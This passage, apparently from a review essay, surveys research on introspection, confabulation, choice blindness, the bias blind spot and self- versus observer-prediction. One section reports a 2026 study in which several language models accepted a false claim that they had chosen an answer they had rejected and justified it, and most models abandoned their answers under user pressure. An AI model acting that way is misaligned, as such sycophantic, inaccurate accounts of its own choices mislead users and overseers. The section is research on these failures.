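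That is much lower than .80, but Cash and Oppenheimer calculated it differently. For each attribute, they checked whether the people who said it mattered more gave it more weight in their choices. Their measure gives no credit for knowing that almost everyone cares more about the mortgage than about the size of the lot, whereas a correlation across one person's attributes does. Fourteen choices also give a rougher estimate of anyone's weights than 100 do.

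People knew less about their decision method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% named the method exactly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Deciders were 24–35% more likely than observers to name it correctly, but the differences were barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Some of the apparent errors may come from the fitting procedure used to judge the answers, since it sometimes misidentified even the simulated choosers' methods.

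Morris and colleagues also described the home task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of .44 for the weights. Only three predicted .80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, at .32. The experts were almost exactly right about method, predicting that 36% would name it correctly. Their forecast shows that the accuracy about weights was surprising, but exceeding the forecast isn't evidence of introspection. The observers also exceeded it, averaging about .63 for homes, though they could not introspect on someone else's choices.

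### What did the deciders have that the observers lacked?

Morris and colleagues conclude that deciders drew on information unavailable to observers, plausibly through introspection. But the observers did have all the information they needed. The researchers calculated the criterion from the same 100 choices, so anyone who ran the fitting program on them would have scored perfectly. The observers couldn't do that calculation in their heads. Deciders presumably can't either, so something else must have helped them, which is a good reason to think they weren't only watching themselves choose. It doesn't show that their reports contained anything a better observer couldn't have learned from the choices.

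The deciders may have had private theories about themselves. A woman who has always hated cramped rooms can say that size mattered to her without remembering any of the 100 choices, and an observer wouldn't know this about her in advance. The researchers tested one version of this idea, in which deciders' theories reflect their backgrounds. A Manhattanite, for example, might assume that she is unusually willing to give up space for a good location. Observers from similar backgrounds should then share the theories and judge more accurately. But demographic similarity explained only about 1% of the variance in observers' accuracy, and the data were more than five times as likely if similarity made no difference as if it did.

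This only addresses theories shared by people of similar backgrounds, as the researchers acknowledge. Two women of the same age, race and city can have different tastes in kitchens, and each can know her own. The researchers add that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, though they should have had better theories about themselves. They also point out that few people have ever chosen a home from a table like this. Neither point seems decisive, because someone can learn that they hate small rooms from seeing only a few homes.

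A useful control would be to ask some people for their weights before the first choice. If their answers were as accurate as reports given afterwards, we would not need to assume that anyone had observed themselves choosing. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same possibility about stockbrokers.

A decider might also remember a plan. If she decided after a few screens to take the bigger home every time, she only has to recall that decision. This is privileged access in the sense used here, because the observer can't recall it, but Nisbett and Wilson would have called the plan content rather than process. The decider also knows where she looked and which choices felt difficult, while the observer saw only what she picked.

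Experiments that change what people want are a better test of whether reports come from fixed beliefs about oneself. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (Carlson, Zoh and colleagues, 2023) compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed, in five experiments with 2,191 participants. The reports were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers shifted people's social preferences, the reports changed to match. A long-held belief about oneself wouldn't change like that, although participants might have worked out how the experiment was influencing them. The reports were also biased, because people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to misstate how much they cared about others.

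A test on attitudes had the opposite result. *Implicit attitudes* are automatic likes and dislikes, which psychologists often measure by how quickly people sort words and pictures. Earlier evidence that people could predict their own implicit attitudes came from familiar subjects such as racial groups, where they could reason from what they already knew. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) created new attitudes in 4,448 participants, pushing the implicit attitude in one direction and the conscious opinion in the other. People's predictions either were unrelated to their implicit attitudes or were accurate only when the attitude and the opinion agreed. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports the same pattern in eight experiments with 6,794 participants, where average predictions moved in the direction of people's conscious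 opinions.

These results show that accurate predictions can disappear when inference leads to the wrong answer, a situation the studies of homes and films never tested. They don't show that people are wrong about their weights, which are different from implicit attitudes.

### Paying attention to one's own choices

The researchers told all the deciders at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, so it is unclear how well people would have done without this instruction. It might have helped them notice how they were choosing, or encouraged them to choose by a rule that was easy to describe. MacCoun found no significant benefit from a similar instruction, though his groups may have been too small to show one.

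Morris (2025), who led the choice studies, proposes in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that people are unaware of many of their mental processes only because their attention is elsewhere, and calls this *internal inattentional blindness*. The title refers to a well-known experiment in which people absorbed in a task failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene, though they could easily see the gorilla once they looked for it.

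For instance, when people judge how common homicides are, they often try to recall examples and go by how easily they come to mind. Someone attending closely might notice herself doing this. Morris doesn't expect her to notice how her memory finds the examples, and thinks people can never become aware of many low-level processes. The hypothesis also leaves open whether she had been wholly unaware of judging this way, or had been dimly aware of it and forgotten.

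The evidence so far is mostly indirect. Therapists and meditation teachers say that people learn to notice thoughts they used to miss, but Morris concedes that "aggregated anecdotes do not sum to good evidence". The closest experimental support came from studies in which people attended to their implicit attitudes and then predicted them well, but Kurdi and colleagues suspect that those predictions were inferences.

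A direct test would start with an influence that people normally miss. For example, people come to like things they have seen repeatedly, but usually deny that familiarity influenced them. Researchers could train participants to attend to their own thoughts, perhaps through meditation, without mentioning this effect. If the participants then reported the influence of familiarity more often, they might have become aware of it or just become better at guessing.

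To tell whether people are aware of the process or just guessing well, Morris suggests testing them with all the showings of an item one after another, when the effect doesn't occur. Common sense wouldn't predict this exception, so a good guesser would still name familiarity as an influence, while someone aware of the process would report that familiarity had played no part. Observers could also take the same training. If they improved as much as the participants, the training probably taught everyone to reason better about people in general.

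A negative result would be harder to interpret. Morris argues that mental events are so brief and faint that people may need a lot of practice, not just an instruction to attend. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore blame almost any failure on too little training. But in the home studies, deciders reached correlations of .80 and .86 after only an instruction. Either attending to one's weights is easy, or people would have known them without the instruction. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, but neither a standard attention test nor people's ratings of their own insight predicted who would do well.

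### Why the 1977 result can still be right

Observers in the 1977 job-applicant experiment did about as well as the readers without seeing the portfolio, while observers in the newer studies saw every choice and still did worse than the deciders. Much of this difference comes from what they had to predict. The 1977 experiment measured accuracy against a group average. Shared beliefs about what people like can predict that average well, and averaging removed any advantage a reader had from knowing how she differed from other people. Morris and colleagues scored one person at a time, so knowing one's own tastes helped much more.

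The influences were also different. Every attribute of a home or film was labeled on the screen, and each was a sensible reason to choose it. Nisbett and Wilson had expected people to report causes like these fairly well and to miss ones like an item's position. The researchers in the newer studies didn't ask about position, and they excluded anyone who picked the left or the right option more than 80% of the time. This is a reasonable way to catch people who aren't reading, but it would also remove a shopper who kept taking whatever was on the right without realizing it.

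People may therefore know how much weight they give to size and still not know how an odd cue affects them. But the newer result is evidence against the broader claim that people explain their choices no better than a stranger could. Nisbett and Wilson's definition of awareness requires people to do better than an observer, and by that definition the deciders were, on average, aware of their weights.

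Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two kinds of influence. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh the attributes in choices like these, in ways that would be hard to guess. If people could accurately report how a cue had changed their weights, neither common sense nor a private theory would easily explain their accuracy.

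## Why do invented reasons feel like real ones?

People rarely struggle to explain a choice, even when the explanation is wrong. The shoppers in the stockings study gave reasons for preferring one of four identical pairs. A sincere explanation that doesn't come from the actual cause of the behavior is called a *confabulation*.

It is hard to prove that a particular person has confabulated. The word-pair study, for example, showed a cue's effect only on a group. Johansson and colleagues found a way to detect confabulation in individuals by getting them to explain choices they had not made.

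### The wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter held up photographs of two women and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. Sometimes he hid a photograph of the other woman behind the chosen one and slid that across instead, so the participant picked up the photograph he or she had just rejected.

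Each of 120 people saw 15 pairs of faces and chose one from each pair. The experimenter swapped the faces in three pairs and asked participants to explain their choices on those three trials and on three ordinary ones. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. Some were shown swapped pairs in which the faces looked fairly alike, and others were shown pairs in which they looked quite different.

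The researchers excluded two people who saw through a fumbled trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these at the time, or 13%. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs they thought had been swapped. The researchers counted a swap as possibly detected even if the person also picked out photographs that had not been swapped, but the total was only 26%. People who could take their time noticed more swaps, but the similarity of the faces made no significant difference.

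Someone who notices one swap will watch for the next. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, report that excluding every trial after a person's first detection lowers the detection rate to 8.2% for swaps noticed at the time and 20.4% overall.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. In a computer version of the experiment, an eye tracker confirmed that the 18 participants looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet they missed 63% of the swaps. The effect also extends beyond photographs. Hall and colleagues (2010) let people choose between two tastes or two smells and then secretly switched the samples. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

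Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. Three raters, who didn't know which were which, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. The scores didn't differ significantly between the two. After a swap, people were no more likely to be lost for words, and they didn't laugh more or say less. They did question their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the explanations.

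Some explanations were plainly confabulated, because they mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had. The researchers give the example of someone who picks a blonde woman and then says she chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations described the face originally chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Many explanations would have fitted either face.

### Are ordinary explanations invented too?

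Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation. If people explain choices they never made in the same way as choices they did make, perhaps they invent most of their reasons, and we would need evidence before accepting that a report is truthful.

The similarity has two possible explanations. The reasons people give for ordinary choices might be mostly confabulated too, or many of them might be true and sound just like confabulated ones. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody knows why the participants made their ordinary choices. We know that dark hair can't be the reason for picking a blonde, but when someone picks a dark-haired woman and mentions her hair, we have nothing to check that reason against, and it may be false even if it is sincere and fluent.

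The explanations were also only a few words long, averaging 33 characters for ordinary choices and 38 for swapped ones, so raters had little chance to notice a difference.

A swapped trial is also unlike most everyday choices. The researchers point out that people who reach for a beer seldom end up holding a glass of milk, so they have little reason to check. In the experiment, a helpful experimenter handed participants a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Trust in the experimenter may partly explain why participants didn't mention the swap, although a thesis by Vogel reports that choice blindness can occur without deception.

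The main limitation for the question of privileged access is that no observers took part. Researchers could show strangers the swapped photographs, tell them that someone had chosen these women, and ask why. If the strangers gave the same reasons as the participants, the participants had probably just described an attractive feature of the face in front of them. Testing ordinary explanations would also require a criterion, such as the pattern in many choices between faces. Without observers and a criterion, choice blindness is compatible with the self-advantage in the studies of homes and films, since a man may know that he generally likes dark hair and still fail to notice that someone has handed him the wrong photograph.

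### Half an hour of questions

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people still had the memory of their choice but hadn't consulted it. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, using the original team's photographs. Each student again made 15 choices, three of them followed by a swap. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other swap, the photograph stayed face down while the experimenter interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

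The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment when the faces appeared, then asked what happened first, what happened next, and how the student knew the decision was made. If the student drifted into generalities or justifications, the interviewer returned to that moment. The interviewer never asked why or suggested what the faces looked like. The student turned over the photograph only at the end.

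The students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. These totals include students who said something only later, in some cases after learning about the trick. Counting only immediate detections, the figures are 8 of 25 and 5 of 48. (The number of trials varies slightly within the paper.)

The difference is large, but the interview changed several things at once. Normally people explain their choice while looking at the wrong face. The interviewed students spent a long time recalling the right face before they saw the wrong one, and this rehearsal could have been enough for them to notice the swap. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. The researchers reply that the interviewer gave no hints about the faces, and that anyone can check this in the recordings.

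The researchers also conclude that the students' accounts of how they chose were reliable. These accounts averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations. Students described zooming in on a mouth, laying one face over the other like a tracing, or imagining how the woman would react if they said hello. But detecting a swap only requires remembering the face, so a student could detect it and still be wrong about what made her choose that face. As a partial check, the researchers suggest comparing what people say about where they looked with a recording of their eye movements.

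The study shows that people can miss a swap without having forgotten their choice. The low detection rates in 2005 therefore measure what people notice in a relaxed situation and may underestimate what they could remember with help.

### Why people trust their own introspection

Before revealing the trick, Johansson and colleagues described it as a hypothetical experiment and asked people whether they would notice the swaps. Of those who had just missed all three swaps, 84% thought they would notice.

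The psychologist Emily Pronin has studied this kind of misplaced trust mainly through people's beliefs about their own biases. In a 2002 paper, Pronin, Lin and Ross described various biases, such as judging in one's own interest, and asked people how susceptible they were. Students rated themselves as less biased than their classmates and the average American, and travelers at an airport thought they were less biased than the other travelers (Pronin, 2006, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*). This tendency to see oneself as less biased than others is called the *bias blind spot*.

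In another of these experiments, people took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. Those who were told they had done well considered the test more valid than did those who were told they had done badly. After the researchers explained this bias, participants were more willing to admit that it might have affected another participant than themselves.

Vanity probably explains part of this, but Pronin thinks another cause is the *introspection illusion*, the tendency to give one's own introspections too much weight as evidence. Suppose a doctor who accepts gifts from a drug company wonders whether they influence her prescriptions. She looks inward and finds only medical reasons. Bias usually works outside awareness, so she would probably find the same reasons whether or not the gifts had influenced her. Yet she takes her failure to find an improper motive as evidence that she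 is unbiased. To judge a colleague, she looks at what he prescribes. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, write that people treat their own introspections as "sovereign" but give other people's much less weight.

The doctor can't read her colleague's mind, but that doesn't fully explain why she relies on his behavior to judge his bias. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler gave observers detailed access to other people's introspections. The blind spot remained, and the observers still judged those people's bias mainly by their behavior.

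People also defined bias differently for themselves and for others. When asked what would make a gambler biased, most chose an action, such as placing a large bet on black, over a thought. They were more likely to define their own bias by their thoughts.

These experiments show how having more information can make the target less accurate. The observer in the last experiment knew the target's thoughts as well as the behavior, and sensibly discounted the thoughts. A target who can't do that may be less accurate than an observer who knows less.

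The bias blind spot alone doesn't show that observers are more accurate. Most people can't be less biased than the typical person, so many who say they are must be wrong, but we can't tell which ones from the ratings. Observers can also be too cynical. Pronin describes research in which students expected payment to influence whether their peers would give blood, but it made no difference to their own plans.

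In *Perception Accuracy of Biases in Self and in Others* (Brycz, 2011), about 200 students read 129 pairs of sentences, each describing a biased and an unbiased way of behaving, and picked the one that was true. Half answered about themselves and half about "most people", and nobody observed a particular person. For 80% of the biases, at least 70% of the students answering about most people picked the biased sentence. Among those answering about themselves, this was so for only 18.6% of the biases. Brycz always counted the biased sentence as correct, so an observer who assumed that everyone had every bias would have got a perfect score, and a student who was free of a bias would have lost a point for saying so.

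Pronin and Kugler also found that the blind spot disappeared among students who first read an article about how much of people's behavior happens outside their awareness. This supports their explanation, since the article was about the limits of introspection. But the students may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Admitting to being as biased as everyone else is also much easier than detecting a bias in a particular judgment.

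### Does the blind spot replicate?

Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the 2002 experiments. They ran three studies with a total of 969 people and registered their plans in advance. People again rated themselves as less biased than others. The average ratings differed by one standard deviation (*d* = −1.00), which psychologists consider a large gap. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary.

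In the one result that differed from the original study, people also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings than others (*d* = −0.34). FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, therefore lists the outcome as mixed. This gap suggests that general self-flattery contributes to the blind spot. It doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Chandrashekar and colleagues found a significantly larger gap for biases than for shortcomings, as the original researchers had predicted.

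*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports that other researchers have found the blind spot in children and in forensic experts. The experts recognized bias as a problem in their colleagues' work but saw much less of it in their own. The blind spot therefore seems well supported. The evidence that introspection causes it is weaker, because it comes mainly from the experiments by Pronin and Kugler, which the 2021 replication did not repeat.

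### Swapped answers from people and models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Annotators pick the better of two answers written by a model, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone swapped their choices.

Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of answers. On four of these, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu then used language models to sort the justifications by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand:

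| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

People clearly justified the wrong answer in only about a fifth of cases. More often they described the answer they had actually chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it, like the students in the interview study. Wu also cites pupil measurements suggesting that some participants in such experiments notice a swap but don't report it. The participants in this study may not have had strong preferences to begin with, since they agreed with the existing annotations of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

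A swap can also change what people prefer. Johansson and colleagues (2013) had people choose between the same faces again, and Wu notes that the swapped preferences carried over to the second choices. This complicates any test that uses later behavior as the criterion, because someone who wrongly says she prefers a face may come to prefer it as a result.

Wu also gave 200 pairs of answers to each of fifteen language models. Each model picked the better answer and explained why. Then came a second message, in one of three versions:

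- **Misattributed choice.** The message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate.
- **Social pressure.** The message named the model's real choice, but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.
- **Control.** The message named the real choice and asked the model to elaborate, without any pressure.

Nine of the models accepted a misattributed choice at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted one between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred this answer, it praised the answer as focused and clear.

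Social pressure was far more effective. The median model changed its answer 91.4% of the time, excluding two models that received the wrong instructions because of a coding error. But changing an answer is not the same as making a false claim about the earlier choice.

Wu repeated the misattribution test with models that had given only their choice, "A" or "B", without an explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six remained almost perfect with or without an explanation. The surge in blindness reported in the abstract, from near zero to over 50%, occurred in one model, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. All fifteen models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

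This isn't a fair parallel to the experiment with faces, because the model's first answer was still in the text it was responding to, while the person could no longer see the face she had chosen. A model can reject the false claim just by rereading its answer, and a second model reading the same conversation could do so equally well. Detecting the misattribution is therefore no evidence of privileged access.

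Accepting the wrong letter isn't good evidence of blindness either. Even in the version without explanations, the model could still read the letter it had chosen. It may have accepted the wrong one because it was deferring to the user, as models readily did under pressure.

In a closer parallel, researchers would edit the conversation to show the model choosing the answer it had rejected. They could then ask the model for its reasons, and ask a second model to explain the same choice from the same edited conversation. If the two explanations were equally convincing, the first model's fluency would not be evidence that it has access to its own reasons.

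### What confidence is worth

Researchers could rely on confidence instead of an observer only if people or models were surer of their true explanations than of their confabulated ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 explanations are true and 40 are confabulated, and that people sound certain about three quarters of each. Keeping only the certain ones leaves 45 true explanations and 30 confabulated ones, so the share of true ones is still 60%.

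The experiments with faces suggest that invented reasons can feel like real ones, at least when people briefly explain quick choices. Asking people how sure they are of their own insight may not help tell the two apart. When the doctor rechecks her motives, she relies on the same introspections that misled her before.

Confidence may be more informative about other things, but researchers can find that out only by checking confident and hesitant reports against a criterion. Even if the confident reports were right more often, an observer might be just as confident and accurate about the target, so researchers would still need to compare the reports with an observer's.

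## Who predicts a person's behavior better, the person or someone else?

When people rate themselves as less biased than their peers, the ratings alone can't show whether they are overrating themselves or underrating others. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) used predictions to study why people similarly expect to be kinder and more generous than others. The error was mostly in people's predictions about themselves.

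David Dunning later gave the results in *The paradox of knowing* (2013):

| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for peers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People's predictions about themselves were 23 to 40 percentage points too high. Their predictions about peers were also too high, but by at most 13 points.

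The students in the daffodil study were predicting what their peers in general would do, so they had no information about any particular student. A stranger with a rough idea of how generous students are could have done as well. The students had that idea too, but didn't apply it when predicting their own behavior.

Not everyone overestimates their own generosity. Dunning describes a study at a summer school on Mallorca, where children predicted how many candies they would give to other children. A week later, those from more individualist countries such as Britain gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately.

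### Knowing how many and knowing who

These averages measure only level accuracy. On correlational accuracy, the result can be the reverse.

Suppose six of ten students vote. Nine had said they would, and the one who said no stays home. An observer who has met them briefly predicts that six will vote, but only four of those six do. When *r* is calculated, each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

| | Students' own predictions | Observer's predictions |
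|---|---|---|
| Number expected to vote (six did) | 9 | 6 |
| Individuals predicted correctly | 7 | 6 |
| Correlation with voting (*r*) | .41 | .17 |

The observer predicts the turnout exactly, while the students overestimate it by 30 percentage points. But the students predict more accurately which of them will vote, because one student correctly says that she won't.

In a 2006 paper on the "mixed blessings" of self-knowledge, Epley and Dunning concluded that knowing about oneself can improve correlational accuracy while making level accuracy worse. For example, a student may know that she will be traveling on election day. This sets her apart from her classmates, so it helps distinguish students who will vote from those who won't. She also knows that she intends to vote, but so do most of her classmates, and many of them won't. Knowing their own intentions therefore raises nearly everyone's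 prediction, including the predictions of students who end up not voting.

An observer may need little information to nearly match people's own correlational accuracy too. In one voting study Dunning describes, peers received five pieces of information about how someone viewed an upcoming election. Their predictions correlated .48 with whether the person voted, compared with .51 for people's own predictions.

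That near-tie is weaker evidence against private knowledge than it seems. In the study with the 61% turnout, the information came from the voters themselves and included how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. If the five facts were of the same kind, the observers were relying on the targets' reports of their own feelings. In that case, the .48 shows that someone else can use such reports about as well as the person who gave them, but not how well an observer would have done without them.

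### Romances and roommates

Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked students who were dating, their roommates and their parents to predict how long the relationship would last. According to a conference release from Newswise (1997), the students were consistently more optimistic than the others and much less accurate. The roommates were the most accurate. The researchers thought the students focused too much on the good side of the relationship, while observers saw both sides.

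So the people with the most evidence made the worst predictions. This fits Ryle's remark that it is hard to be neutral about oneself, but it counts against any simple rule that more evidence makes predictions more accurate. The roommates could presumably observe the couple more than the parents could, so having more information may have helped among the observers.

A student may also feel disloyal telling a researcher that the relationship will be over by summer. The prediction is then partly a declaration of commitment, so its inaccuracy is weaker evidence of what the student privately expects. The same doubt applies to a survey of 137 people applying for marriage licenses, which the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning describes. They correctly estimated that half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance at zero.

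### When will it be finished?

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross phoned 37 psychology students who were nearing the end of an honors thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished within the next two semesters had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

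People expect their own project to go to plan, even though they know most similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. A later paper, *Backward planning*, lists evidence of it from personal, academic and work tasks.

The thesis predictions still correlated .77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer usually did.

The students could have given dates that made them look diligent. To test this, Buehler and colleagues asked another group about everyday projects and told some of them that the researchers would check their predictions. Telling them this made no difference. On average, the students in this group were 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, but finished 37% of them on time.

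The researchers then gave students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer secretly recorded when they finished. Later, other students acted as observers, and each tried to predict when one of the first students, the target, had finished. Every observer saw the target's deadline and prediction. Some also read the thoughts the target had written down while predicting, some read how the target usually managed deadlines, and some read both.

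| | Average prediction (actual average: 6.8 days) | Average size of error | Correlation with actual times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5.5 days | 1.8 days | .60 |
| Observers given thoughts | 8.0 days | 2.8 days | .51 |
| Observers given past record | 8.8 days | 2.7 days | .64 |
| Observers given both | 8.7 days | 2.6 days | .59 |

The observers avoided the targets' optimism but were too pessimistic. Their errors were larger on average, though not significantly so, and their correlations were about the same, so the study doesn't show that observers predict better.

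The targets' past record can't fully explain the observers' pessimism, because observers who saw only the targets' thoughts also predicted that the targets would finish later than they did. Still, the record was a poor guide here, since a record helps only if the new task resembles the old ones. The targets had said they typically finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one earlier, perhaps because it was so short.

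It is also unclear how much the observers contributed. They had read the targets' own predictions, and their predictions correlated with those at between .57 and .65, so some of their correlational accuracy may have come from the targets. Testing this would require observers who hadn't seen the self-predictions, or a measure of the observers' incremental validity over the self-predictions.

### Where self-predictions go wrong

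People mispredict their own behavior partly because they give too much weight to their intentions. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting, 71% of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done and 3% were about possible obstacles. In *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* (2012), Helzer and Dunning compared people's predictions of their own upcoming exam scores with a peer's predictions of the same scores. People gave more weight than peers did to the score they were aiming for and less to past results. This difference explained why the peers were less optimistic and therefore more accurate. Yet self-predictions and peer predictions correlated equally well with the actual scores.

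A simple formula shows how both can be true. Suppose that everyone predicts a score by averaging the target's aspiration and past result, with weight *w* on the aspiration:

prediction = *w* × aspiration + (1 − *w*) × past result

If every student aims for 15 points more than last time, the formula reduces to

prediction = past result + 15*w*

A student with a *w* of .8 adds 12 points to her last score, and a peer with a *w* of .2 adds 3. If all the students and peers use these weights, every self-prediction is 9 points higher than the matching peer prediction, but both sets rank the students in the same order and correlate equally with the actual scores. Real aspirations vary more than this. If they carry information that past results don't, taking them into account can improve correlational accuracy.

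Helzer and Dunning found that participants considered past behavior more informative for predicting someone else, but thought that anyone predicting the participants themselves should look at their aspirations.

People also neglect the situation. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning described an experiment to students in which an assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked whether they would help pick them up. Bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Dunning gives these figures:

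| | Alone | In a group of three | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for oneself | about 90% | about 90% | about 0 |
| Prediction for others | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| What happened | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

The students understood how a group affects other people but didn't expect it to affect them. Jarrett (2012), in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own*, sums up Balcetis and Dunning's work by calling us good social psychologists but poor self-psychologists. This slightly overstates the observers' accuracy. They correctly predicted the effect of the group but overestimated how many people would help by 22 points in one situation and 27 in the other. An observer can therefore be right about what affects behavior and still have poor level accuracy.

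People can overlook what would help them as easily as what would hinder them. In another study that Dunning describes, people thought a service offering savings tips and monitoring would do almost nothing to help them keep to a budget, because they believed their success depended on how strongly they meant to save. They expected the service to make other people 17% more likely to succeed. When researchers randomly assigned people to the service, it made them about 11% more likely to succeed. The predictions about other people were therefore more accurate than the predictions people made about themselves, though they were too high.

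People in the think-aloud study also rarely thought about base rates, meaning how often or how quickly something has happened in similar cases. Only 7% of their thoughts were about past projects. Buehler and colleagues had some of the students with the computer tutorial first recall how close to the deadline they usually finished, but these students were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and describe how that might happen.

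Even then, their predictions were no more accurate. The average error was 1.9 days, against 1.8 for students without the instructions, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was not significantly stronger. Some students had become too pessimistic, which offset those who were still too optimistic. A prediction method can therefore remove the average bias without making individual predictions more accurate.

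A chess rating is an observer that uses only base rates, since organizations calculate it from a player's results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study of 3,088 tournament players with public ratings. Players with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against someone with the same rating, and weaker players expected to win even more. Their results over the next year showed that they were overconfident, even though they had frequent and accurate feedback, like the bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic*. On average, the rating predicts results better than the players do, although it leaves out things they know about themselves, such as how hard they have been studying openings.

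However, observers in the tutorial study who had read the targets' plans still predicted a later finish than the targets did, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their caution. Observers were also about four times as likely as the targets to mention possible problems. They apparently treated the plans as claims to evaluate, while the targets were focused on planning.

Most of this evidence about what people considered comes from their own reports, and the tutorial study shows how incomplete such reports can be. Students with two weeks to finish predicted 7.9 days on average and those with one week predicted 3.9, so the deadline clearly affected their predictions, yet only 4% mentioned it when reporting their thoughts. Buehler and colleagues suspect that the students would have acknowledged the deadline if asked, and may have left it out because the experimenter obviously knew about it. Students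 could likewise have considered past experience without mentioning it, but the researchers found no sign that those who did mention it made less biased predictions. The exercise that removed the bias is better evidence that base-rate neglect matters, though it may have worked simply by making students imagine a less cheerful scenario.

### When a prediction changes the behavior

All these comparisons assume that the target would have done the same thing without being asked. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman showed that this isn't always true. He asked some students to predict whether they would agree to a request and later made the request for real. He also made it to students who had not predicted anything. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, list the results of his three experiments:

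| Request | Complied without predicting | Predicted they would comply | Complied after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the national anthem over the phone | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Spend three hours collecting for charity | 4% | 48% | 31% |

The self-predictions were very inaccurate about what students did when nobody had asked for a prediction, missing by 44 points for the charity. They were much closer to what the predictors themselves later did, and for singing they were off by only two points. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. Spangenberg and Greenwald suggest that predicting reminds people of the gap between their principles and their behavior, and that people then change their behavior to close it.

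If predicting their own behavior makes people more likely to act as they predicted, they would have an advantage over an observer that has nothing to do with self-knowledge. A student who says she will collect for charity can make herself right by doing it, but a roommate who keeps his prediction from her can't influence the outcome.

The correlation between predictions and behavior can rise too. Suppose 48 of 100 students predict that they will volunteer. If only four volunteer, as in the group that made no predictions, the correlation can't exceed .21, even if all four are among the 48. If 31 volunteer, it can reach .70, so the students could look far more perceptive without knowing themselves any better.

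Sherman's experiments were small, with between 36 and 91 people each, and asking people to predict their behavior usually changes it less than he found. In a 1986 election in Seattle, asking for a prediction made no difference to turnout among 1,139 people, perhaps because about 87% voted anyway. Across the eleven studies that Spangenberg and Greenwald found, the average correlation between being asked and acting was .13. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, combined 96 studies that asked people about their behavior or their thoughts about it. The average effect was about a seventh of a standard deviation, and it varied with how well the studies guarded against bias.

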